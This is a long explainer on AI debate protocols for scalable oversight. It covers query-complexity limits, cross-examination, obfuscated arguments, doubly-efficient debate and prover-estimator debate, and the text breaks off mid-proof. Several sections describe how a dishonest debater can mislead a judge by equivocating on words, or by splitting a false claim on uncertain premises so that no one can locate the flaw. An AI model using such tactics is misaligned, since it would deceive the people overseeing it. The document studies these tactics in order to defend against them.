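Longer statements raise the limit, but only because they give the judge more to follow. A judge who can follow ten statements of 20 bits each follows 200 bits in total, so the limit is 2^200 features, or about 10⁶⁰. Checking more features at the end helps much less. Checking 100 features instead of one lets the judge settle at most 100 times as many, while following seven more binary steps multiplies the limit by 128.

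### Counting the bits the judge reads

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more general form of this limit. Their judge can read any bit of the input or the transcript, choosing each one based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits, ℓ, that such a judge can read under rules that let the honest debater win on every input, whatever the dishonest debater does.

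The judge always begins with the same bit. That bit is 0 or 1, so there are at most two possibilities for which bit comes next, then four for the one after that. Over all possible readings, the judge can look at no more than

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1

different places. The verdict can't depend on anything else. If the true answer depends on *n* features, all of them must be among these places, so ℓ must be greater than log₂ *n*.

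When ℓ is 20, there are 1,048,575 places, so a conjunction of 1,048,576 features needs at least 21 queries. Halving uses 21, with 20 for the choices of left or right and one for the feature itself, so no protocol can do better on this question. With only 20 queries, halving settles 524,288 features, and no protocol could settle more than 1,048,575.

The judge must be able to trust whatever it reads from the input. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of a question that is too large to show in full, such as a 10-gigapixel image of the sky, but only if the debaters can't falsify those parts. Debaters can't usefully argue about whether a hidden coin shows heads if nobody uncovers it.

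For other questions, the number of queries depends on the circuit that computes the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the name cross-examination for the method in which one debater writes out the whole calculation and the other challenges a single gate. Suppose that Alice argues for no and Bob for yes:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit, including the final output.
2. Bob either accepts her calculation or gives the number of one gate.
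3. The judge reads that number, Alice's value for the gate, and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if Alice's value doesn't follow from the inputs, or if he has pointed to the final output and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true answer is no, Alice writes the correct values and Bob can't find a mistake. If the answer is yes, the final output should be 1. If Alice writes 1 there, Bob points to it. If she writes 0, she has made a mistake at some gate, and Bob points to that gate. Giving the gate's number takes log₂(number of gates) bits, and the three values add three more.

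For any question with a small circuit, these bounds nearly determine how many queries the judge needs. If the answer depends on *n* features and the circuit has 8*n* gates, the judge needs more than log₂ *n* queries and at most log₂ *n* + 6.

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues saw a serious obstacle to proving that some question in NP needs more queries than that. Any question that needs at least log₂ *n* + 6 queries also needs a circuit of at least 8*n* gates, and at the time nobody could prove that a specific question in NP needed more than about 5*n*. Weis removed that obstacle in November by proving that a specific function needs a number of gates that grows faster than any fixed multiple of *n*. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, reached the same bound by another route and extended it to SAT, the NP problem of whether some assignment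 satisfies a logical formula, for particular ways of writing the formulas down. However, a question that needs many gates may still need few queries, so these results don't settle how many queries SAT takes.

### Reading at random

A judge who accepts an occasional mistake can save effort by reading bits at random, provided that bad ones are common. If a tenth of the clauses in a contract are bad, a small sample will almost certainly include one. But a single bad clause makes a conjunction false, and if only one of a million clauses is bad, a random sample of 1,000 misses it 99.9% of the time.

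Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, even with debaters to guide the judge, randomness reduces how much the judge must read by very little. A judge who is wrong at most a third of the time must still be prepared to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits, which is 17 bits for *n* = 1,048,576 features.

Their proof again compares, for each feature that matters, two worlds that differ only in that feature and have different true answers. If Alice argues for no exactly as she honestly would in one world, and Bob argues for yes exactly as he honestly would in the other, the same transcript could occur in both worlds, with a different debater honest in each. The judge can then tell the worlds apart only by reading the feature itself.

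If the judge reads fewer than log₂ *n* − 3 bits, all its possible readings together cover fewer than an eighth of the features. For each feature in the remaining seven-eighths, the judge gives the same verdict in both worlds and is wrong in one of them, so it is wrong in at least 7/16 of all cases, or about 44%. Choosing what to read at random can't lower this error rate, because the result is an average over fixed reading plans that all do at least this badly.

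An older theorem seems to contradict this because it doesn't count the bits of the question that the judge reads. Drucker describes how Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved that, for any question in PSPACE, a randomised judge who can read the whole question needs to read only a fixed number of bits of the debate, however long the question is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits read from both. The older theorem wouldn't help if the question were a contract of a million clauses and the judge had time to read only a few of them.

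Drucker made these debates much shorter, with a length nearly proportional to the size of the original judge's circuit. The debaters have to write their exchange in an error-correcting code. If the true answer is no, the honest debater can then ensure that the transcript differs in many places from any transcript that would win for yes. The other debater finally adds a proof that the original judge would have said yes, in a format that lets the new judge expose a false proof by checking a few random bits. This format, like the similar encoding for NP problems, is no use if the original judge's calculation includes asking people what they think.

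### Letting the debaters do the judge's work

The judge in the PSPACE theorem may do any polynomial amount of work, which can be far too much for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination to shift most of this work to the debaters. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the whole calculation the original judge would use to reach a verdict. Bob points to one step, and the new judge checks only that step. If the calculation has *m* gates, the new judge reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits.

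If the question has *n* bits and *m* is *n*ᶜ for some fixed *c*, the new judge reads *c* log₂ *n* + 3 bits. This is O(log *n*), meaning at most a constant multiple of log *n* once *n* is large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions a judge can settle with O(log *n*) queries are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly.

This class is PSPACE with hints. For each question length, the computer receives a hint of polynomial length, the same for all questions of that length. The hints are necessary because the definition of query complexity allows a different judge for each length, and there may be no single program that produces all these judges.

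In the other direction, suppose a judge makes *a* log₂ *n* queries. There are fewer than *n*ᵃ places that the judge could ever read. The debaters can leave out any round that the judge could never read. What they say later might depend on a missing round, so an honest debater imagines the opponent's reply in that round and continues as if the opponent had made it. The remaining debate has polynomial length. The judge's plan for what to read fits into a table of polynomial size, which serves as the hint.

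For a question a million bits long, log₂ *n* is about 20. The new judge needs about 23 queries if the original judge's circuit has a million gates, about 43 if it has *n*² gates, and about 63 if it has *n*³. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided", but their theorems support that figure only when the circuit is not much larger than the question. Still, even 63 bits is very little to read about a million-bit question.

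Repeating the technique doesn't reduce the number further, because the new judge does so little work that identifying one step of it would take about as many bits as the judge already reads.

A more serious difficulty is that Alice can write out the judge's calculation only if she knows exactly what it is. She can do this for a program that counts the score in Go, but not for a person who reads both sides and finds one more convincing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries debate needs when the judge is a language model that the debaters can't see inside, or has to consult people. They also leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

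### Features that depend on one another

The 2^N limit applies when any one feature could be false while all the others stay the same. The proof needs this to get two worlds that differ in a single feature. If the features depend on one another, the judge may need far fewer steps.

Suppose the judge must decide whether a million cells in a spreadsheet column are correct. If the same formula produced every cell, the judge can check the formula once. But if somebody might have typed over one of the cells by hand, any cell could be wrong on its own, and finding the bad one takes twenty steps. The judge therefore needs good reason to believe that no cell is an exception, and the debaters may have to argue about that first.

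A weaker pattern can also help. If a machine's only possible fault always spoils a whole block of 1,024 features, the judge needs to check only one feature from the right block. A set of 1,048,576 features contains 1,024 such blocks, so ten steps are enough instead of twenty.

In mathematics, a judge can sometimes settle infinitely many features. For example, the statement that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*² is a conjunction with one feature for each *n*: 1 = 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. If these facts were independent, no finite number of steps would be enough to check them all. But the next odd number after the first *n* is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so if the statement holds for one value of *n*, it holds for the next. This means the 700th case can't be the only one that fails. Since the statement holds for 1, it holds for every *n*, and the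 judge can check this proof in a minute.

Other true statements about all numbers have only very long proofs, or none at all from a given set of axioms. So the features have to follow a pattern, and someone also has to find a proof of that pattern short enough for the judge to follow.

A short question can also refer to a huge number of features. "Does this program return a positive number for every 100-bit input?" is a conjunction of 2^100 features, one for each input, although the program might fit on a page. To show that the answer is no, a debater names one input, which takes 100 bits, and the judge runs the program on it. In general, a polynomial-time judge can follow polynomially many bits, so it can handle 2^poly(*n*) features, where poly(*n*) is any polynomial in the length of the question. This is consistent with the 2^N limit, because N is at least 100 here.

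Irving and colleagues use this to count prime numbers. The fastest method they cite would take roughly 2^50 steps, or about 10¹⁵, to count the primes below 2^100. In a debate, Alice gives the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range, and Bob says which half she has miscounted. After 100 halvings, Alice and Bob disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge, who until then has only added and subtracted, tests that number. For example, there are 25 primes up to 100, of which 15 are no greater than 50. If Alice says there are 26, her count for at least one half must be wrong.

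The 2^N argument can't show that a question like this is too hard, because once the question is written down, no feature can vary independently. For these questions, the limit on what a polynomially long debate can settle is PSPACE.

### How much the debaters have to do

Query complexity doesn't count how much the debaters write. For the million-bit question whose original judge needs *n*³ gates, the judge reads only 63 bits, but Alice has to write 10¹⁸ bits, or 125 petabytes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a debate with ℓ queries needs at most 2^ℓ rounds. This bound still allows about a million rounds for 20 queries and about 9 × 10¹⁸ for 63.

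Halving makes the transcript much shorter, but the debaters still have to know what to write in it. To choose the right half of a million features, a debater has to know which half contains the false one. In the debate about the computer with 1,000 bits of memory, Alice writes only 1,000 bits in her first turn, but unless she finds a shortcut, she must run the program for 2^999 steps to learn those bits.

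A judge who can follow 100 binary steps could in principle settle a conjunction of 10³⁰ independent features, far more than all the world's computers could store. So in practice, the debaters will usually reach the limit of what they can search long before they reach the limit of what the judge can settle.

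## When the honest debater cannot find the false part

Halving settles a conjunction of a million features only if the honest debater knows where to find a false one. If she says that the features are not all true, she has to pick the half with the false one at each of twenty halvings. If she knows that exactly one feature is false but not which one, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million. The judge will almost certainly check a true feature and declare her opponent the winner.

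A debater with limited computing power can know that a claim is false without being able to find the part that makes it false. Unbounded debaters avoid this problem because they can check every feature before the debate starts.

### A number that is certainly not prime

For example, we can show that 91 is not prime without finding its factors, 7 and 13. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 64. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea. A computer can run it quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a comparably fast way to factor them.

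In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The honest debater says it has factors, and supports this with a primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has none, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither contains one. If the honest debater challenges a range, the dishonest debater divides it in two again.

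The honest debater knows that at least one of her opponent's claims is false. If she could always tell which, she could find a factor in about a thousand choices and break a code that nobody has been able to break. Since she can't, she can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her proof.

Barnes and Christiano use this example to show the structure of the problem. They don't think the example itself would defeat debate, because the honest debater's proof is short enough to check, and she could explain to the judge why a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a 300-digit factor.

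The example assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has refuted for ordinary computers. An Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle processors to factor the 270-digit RSA-896 in September 2026, but RSA-2048 is still out of reach, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The record came from pooling computing capacity and involved no new algorithm, as *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes. Anthropic's cryptographic breakthrough of November 2026 doesn't affect the example because it is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, which *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as the basis of some newer encryption.

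### The debates that revealed the problem

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people in the second half of 2019. They took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. For example, what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts? It stays the same. Debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who did not. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

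Early debates fell well short of this, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Having debaters focus on one claim at a time stopped some of the evasion, but *Writeup* describes how dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. One argued that water would spill over when air escaped from an iceberg. He used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending one step and the ice plus the trapped air when defending another.

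The team's remedy was to let a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that step. This is the original form of cross-examination, which the team had to approximate because human debaters can't be copied. In theory, cross-examination extends what debate between unbounded debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions where a yes has a proof that may be exponentially long.

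Cross-examination didn't help when the honest debater couldn't find the mistake. In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was sure that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

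The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge anyway. But the team wanted the judge to settle one small claim, because weighing two large arguments against each other seemed unlikely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could construct this kind of argument for every physics question they had been studying. They gave worked examples as evidence, but no figures for how often the tactic won. When a reader asked whether they had checked that other experts couldn't find the flaws, Barnes said they had not done so systematically.

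### How to hide a mistake from yourself

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the mistake is, and it helps him if he doesn't. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose he has to defend a false claim F. He picks some statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The two statements together prove F, so one of them must be false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, but neither debater knows which one is false.

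If the honest debater challenges claim 1, he picks another uncertain statement, B, and splits the claim again:

1. If B is true, then A is true.
2. If that conditional holds, then A is true.

If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. He can split claim 2 of the original pair in the same way. Two rounds of splitting produce four claims, and twenty produce about a million. The result is a conjunction with one false part, and each part has only a one in a million chance of being the false one.

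The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that would probably be true if his answer were right but is about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He can defend the subclaim honestly if it is true and use it as a premise if it is false. Once he has enough false premises, he can argue from them for almost anything.

A numerical version of this problem affects the prime-counting debate, in which one debater gives a total and the other says which half of the range is miscounted. Suppose both debaters can count short ranges exactly but can only estimate long ones. The dishonest debater adds 8 to the true total, then raises his estimate for each half a little so that the two add up to it. The honest debater can't tell which half is worse, so she picks at random. As *Writeup* explains, each choice leaves out about half the remaining errors.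 After three or four halvings, there is probably less than one error left in her part of the range, and by the time that part is short enough to count, his figure for it is likely to be correct.

### Why the judge can't tell

An obfuscated argument has so many steps, and so few flawed ones, that a random search is unlikely to find a flaw. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say where the argument goes wrong.

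A sound argument can look almost the same as an obfuscated one. It may also depend on many steps all being right, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it has a flaw he can't locate. In both cases, one debater says that the argument is reliable and the other says that it probably contains an error. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct too. If one step in a million is wrong, the judge has to check half a million at random for an even chance of finding it.

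The judge can't adopt a simple rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. If an argument stands until someone finds a flaw, obfuscated arguments win, but if a debater can defeat an argument by saying that it must contain a flaw somewhere, no long argument can win, however sound.

The honest debater could escape this problem by convincing the judge that her opponent would have found any flaw in her argument. Barnes and Christiano add the condition that she can't do this. She might be unable to because the claim is false, because she doesn't know whether it is true, or because she knows it from long experience that she can't put into an argument.

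One reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether her opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's reason for thinking so might be a feeling, built up over many physics problems, that one approach is messy and another is clean. Debate is poorly suited to verifying that sort of knowledge. An obfuscated argument can therefore succeed even if it looks odd to an expert, as long as the expert can't explain to the judge what is odd about it.

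Honest arguments in the physics debates were unwieldy too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of them, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. The biggest disagreement about any of the smallest claims was over whether the claim was almost 100% or only 96% likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

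*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still names this problem as the main way debate could fail to reproduce the answer a full examination would give.

### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments in advance. Barnes replied that this would work only for arguments short enough to write out. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this approach into a theory they call doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

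Suppose a client wants to know whether a contract is safe to sign and has instructions for checking it that require many human judgments. Alice says it is safe, and Bob disagrees.

The debate works like the cross-examination of a circuit, except that some steps are human judgments. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, predicting what people would say wherever the instructions call for a judgment. Bob then points to one step. The judge checks only that step and, if it is a human judgment, asks people that question. Alice wins if the step is correct; otherwise Bob wins.

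If Alice is lying, Bob can find a mistake by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing his entries with hers. The first entry where they differ must be a mistake by Alice, because all the earlier entries match. Finding the mistake therefore takes no more work than answering the question honestly.

The dishonest debater in the factoring example couldn't use his trick here, because "There is no factor in this range" isn't a step the judge can check. The debater would have to write out the division for every number in the range, and he would never finish.

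The resources needed depend on the number of steps T in the computation, the length *l* of a question to people, and the memory S the computation uses. The table below omits constant factors. Its last row is for people whose answers vary, and K measures how sensitive the result is to that variation.

| Version | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation | T log T | S log T | constant |
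| Writing it all out | T log T | *l* log T | constant |
| Writing it all out, answers vary | K²T log T | K² + *l* log T | K² |

If a computation's length T grows from a million steps to a billion, log₂ T rises only from about 20 to 30, and in the second version the judge still asks people at most one question. After training, the debate continues without a human judge, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

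These protocols cover any question that a computer could answer in polynomial time if it could consult people. They also cover questions where a proposed solution can be checked that way, as in NP. For these, Alice first states a solution, and the debate is about whether it passes the check. The honest debater's work takes polynomial time only once she has the solution, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model can find one.

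When answers vary, the theory also covers MA, which is like NP except that the checker may make random choices and occasional mistakes. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that if debaters can do only polynomial work, debate can be trusted only for conclusions in MA, far short of PSPACE, which unbounded debaters can reach.

### When people don't always agree

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the instructions say to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Some people will see a flaw where others don't. In the version of debate for varying answers, Alice therefore predicts the probability that a person would find a flaw in a given study. If she says three quarters and Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

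If Bob doesn't object, the debaters need to turn the probability into a yes or no so that the computation can go on, without either of them choosing the result. Each side contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the result is 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the answer is yes. The result is properly random as long as one side's number is. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record decides the debate. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 3/5, which repeated debates can raise.

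But Alice could misstate every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and these errors could add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if the probabilities of people's answers change by at most δ, the probability that the final answer is yes must change by less than K × δ.

A conjunction is about as bad as possible by this measure. If people are certain to approve each of 1,000 clauses, all 1,000 are certain to pass, but if each probability drops by 0.001, the chance that they all pass falls to 37%. So K is about 1,000, the number of clauses. The method saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T, so it saves none for a conjunction of judgments on which people waver. A majority vote with a clear margin is far less sensitive.

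The protocol as published needs about 20 million human answers even in a favourable case, where K equals 1. It sets the judge's sample at 192*d*² × ln 100, where *d* is 150K rounded up. A more careful analysis might reduce this number a great deal. The number is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

### Proofs too long to write down

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up what made debate attractive, the ability to explore a small part of an argument too large for anyone to write out. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a model that submits a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

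Some knowledge may not fit into a record of practical length. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A model may have learned a rule of thumb from its whole training set, and the full justification for that rule would be about as long as the training set.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, considers the reply that this problem can't be a fundamental obstacle. Human judgment and whatever the model does are both computations, so a version of the model's computation in steps people can follow should be only polynomially longer. This is plausible, but the longer version could still be too long to use, for example if the model needs 10 steps and people need 10¹⁰⁰.

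The follow-up therefore models two sources of answers, human judgment and the model's trained judgment, which can answer more questions. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that rely on the model's judgment, and justifying each would take 1,000 steps small enough for a human to judge, so the full version would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes only about 2,000. She writes the short version, Bob challenges one step, and she writes out the justification for that step alone. Bob then challenges one step of the justification, and the judge checks that step.

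This works if Bob knows which of the 1,000 steps is wrong. But there may be questions that even the model can't answer. Alice can build her argument entirely from such questions and make up the answers. If one of the answers is wrong and Bob can't tell which, he has to examine all 1,000 justifications, so the debate no longer saves any work.

### Testing a debater on similar questions

The follow-up explores a way for Bob to expose the bluff. If Alice says she can tell which ranges contain a factor of a huge number, Bob can multiply two large primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. Bob knows the factors, but the copy can't see how he made the number. If the copy claims to know the answer and gets it wrong, Bob can move the debate to this question and prove the answer wrong.

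Bob must be able to create a question together with a secret answer, which the follow-up calls a trapdoor. Alice must also be unable to tell the test question from one that could come up in a real debate. Otherwise she can bluff in the debate and admit ignorance in the test.

For some problems Bob can't create such a question. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. If the problem is to find an input that gives an output fixed in advance, Bob can't produce a solved example any more easily than Alice can. But if he may choose the output, he can pick a secret input, hash it, and ask Alice to find an input that gives the same output.

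This suggests letting Bob adjust the question to fit an answer he already has. Suppose the problem is whether a map has a route between two towns within a certain length. Bob could draw a route at random, then ask whether there is a route within the limit if his is short enough, or one longer than the limit if it isn't. Either way, his route proves the answer is yes. Finding the shortest route is easy, but finding a long one that never visits the same place twice is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. An honest Alice might therefore be unable to answer the test, so failing it would prove nothing.

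A commenter raised the more basic objection that the copy of Alice could just say "I don't know." Under the proposed rules, Bob would then have to go back to the original argument and pick a step, which he couldn't do in the first place. The reply was that her ignorance should count against her if the test questions are as hard as the ones in her argument, but that nobody knew how to usefully define this kind of similarity.

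Another commenter hoped that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in circumstances people can recognise, since the debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims. The reply distinguished factoring from milder cases, such as searching for the best available plan, where more work steadily produces better answers. In the milder cases, giving Bob more computing time than Alice may be enough to expose a poor answer, but when factoring, he gets no useful result until he finds a factor. The same discussion mentioned a different protocol with better properties, presumably prover-estimator debate, in which Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true.

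## Protocols that admit only arguments robust to small errors

A debater who can't find the false part of an argument may still be able to estimate how likely each part is to be false. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which these estimates are enough to defeat an obfuscated argument. However, an honest debater can lose with a correct argument if a small error in it would have overturned the conclusion, as in a long conjunction. Later results suggest that other protocols can't do much better if the honest side can learn about human judgment only by asking questions.

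### Estimating instead of finding

Alice, the prover, has made a claim. Bob, the estimator, never has to say where it goes wrong.

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true. His figure for one subclaim may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right.
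4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and they start again.

In earlier forms of recursive debate, the opponent chose which subclaim to pursue, so he had to know where the flaw was. In this protocol, Alice chooses, and she benefits only if she knows where Bob is wrong.

In every round but the last, the judge compares the probabilities Bob gives the subclaims with the one he gave earlier to the claim they support. Suppose he gave the claim a 30% chance, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%. Alice gains points if she said that 30% was too low and loses points if she said it was too high. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true and compares Bob's probability with that answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. If the factor is 10, Alice loses at most 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 points in the first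 four rounds, and a clear win in the fifth earns her close to 10,000. So if Bob lies at the start, an honest Alice can make up her early losses when he contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him.

Now suppose Alice is the dishonest one and claims, as in the factoring debate, that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one range does, but not which. He gives her main claim a probability of zero and each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. These figures are consistent, because he can add that if the first nine ranges contain no factor, the tenth does.

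Alice can't find the factor either. If she picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time. The tenth time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Splitting the range into ten smaller ones doesn't help her, because Bob gives each of those a 99% chance of not containing the factor.

The proof extends this to any strategy Alice might use. It starts with arbitrary estimates for Bob and corrects them whenever Alice can tell, on average, that they are off. After a limited number of corrections, her guesses about Bob's errors are hardly better than coin flips. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. It proves only that a good enough Bob exists and doesn't need much more computing power than Alice, so training still has to find him. The proof also has Bob keep a probability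 for every combination of answers to the subclaims, which is practical only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what would happen if only Alice knew where the flaw was, Irving replied that the protocol assumes two similar models. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could steer the debate in ways that Bob couldn't counter.

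*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives two guarantees. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is stable. If she is dishonest, Bob can win on average, whether or not her argument is stable.

### Why an honest argument must be stable

Suppose Alice correctly says that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are sound. Bob gives each clause a 99% chance of being sound. The chance that all 1,000 are sound is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so Bob can call the contract almost certainly unsafe without contradicting himself. Alice knows he is wrong, but whichever clause she picks, his figure is off by only one percentage point, which earns her almost nothing. His estimates follow the same pattern as in the factoring debate, where he was telling the truth.

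An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion only slightly. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should lead to about 95% confidence in the conclusion. A programmer who wants to show Bob that her code works could supply many tests, so that together the results convince him even if he has doubts about each one.

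The original proof defined stability incorrectly. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the July 2026 version as co-authors. The old definition limited how far Bob's conditional probabilities could be from the truth, while the new one limits only the error in his overall probability for each subclaim. The difference matters when subclaims can fail together. Suppose a conclusion rests on 99 sound papers, and Bob says there is a 10% chance that they all used the same faulty dataset. His overall probability that any given paper is sound is 90%, which is only ten points too low. But he also says that if the first paper is wrong, the second is certainly wrong too. That conditional probability is as far from the truth as it can be, so the old definition excluded this kind of doubt.

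Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, admired the technical work but thought it should not be "a substantial update" on whether these arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the problem had always been how to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved her original examples. She read the stability condition as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a conjunction or a proof that needs every step to be correct.

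Irving agreed with her. Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, thought the result should change more minds, since many people had not realised that obfuscation could keep honest debaters from winning some debates without letting dishonest ones win. I think both views are right, because they address different questions. The protocol makes it safer to trust a claim that wins, but it doesn't make it possible for the conjunction to win.

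### A measure of sensitivity

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob no longer estimates anything. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the main claim, such as "true if most of them are true" or "true if all of them are".

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and says whether each is true or false. She loses at once if her answers don't imply the claim she is defending.
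2. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors. She also loses if the result, ρ, is above an agreed limit.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion. It becomes the current claim.
4. After *d* levels, the judge checks the subclaim that remains. Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it, and she claims that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers are sound and supportive, so at least 17 of her 66 are not. A paper picked at random from the 66 then has at least a 17/66 chance, about a quarter, of exposing her error. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single bad one would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

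To define ρ for any rule, we need the idea of a sensitive block. This is a set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. In the example with 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ, so that the weights in every sensitive block *B* add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is ρ:

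ρ = min Σᵢ *t*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every *i*, and Σ_{i∈B} *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Bob then picks subclaim *i* with probability

*p*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ / (*t*₁ + … + *t*_q).

Complexity theorists call ρ the fractional block sensitivity, and they usually define it the other way round. They give a weight *w*_B to each sensitive block, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1, and make the overall total as large as possible:

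ρ = max Σ_B *w*_B, where *w*_B ≥ 0 for every *B*, and Σ_{B∋i} *w*_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*.

The two programs always give the same number. The first measures how much checking it takes to cover every way the conclusion could fail, and the second measures how many ways it could fail that don't overlap much.

| What Alice says | Weights | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1/17 for each of the 66 | about 3.9 |
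| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1 for each of the 50 | 50 |
| All 99 clauses are sound, and all must be | 1 for each clause | 99 |
| Not all 99 clauses are sound, because clause 40 is bad | 1 for clause 40 | 1 |
| The data are genuine and all 98 reanalyses agree; the claim needs genuine data and at least 50 reanalyses | 1 for the data, 1/49 for each reanalysis | 3 |

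The third and fourth rows show again that the conjunction question is unfair. An argument that all the clauses are sound has the highest possible sensitivity for 99 subclaims, while an argument that a specific clause is bad has the lowest. In the last row, Bob checks the data a third of the time, because a problem in the data would be enough to overturn the conclusion.

This measure corresponds to the corrected definition of stability. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρδ. With 66 of 99 papers in favour, an error of one percentage point per paper changes the probability of the conclusion by less than four points. With 99 clauses that must all be sound, the same error per clause can change it by up to 99 points if Bob supposes that exactly one clause is bad in almost every case.

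### Why Bob catches a false claim

Suppose Alice's current claim is false and her argument passes both checks. Let *B* be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly.

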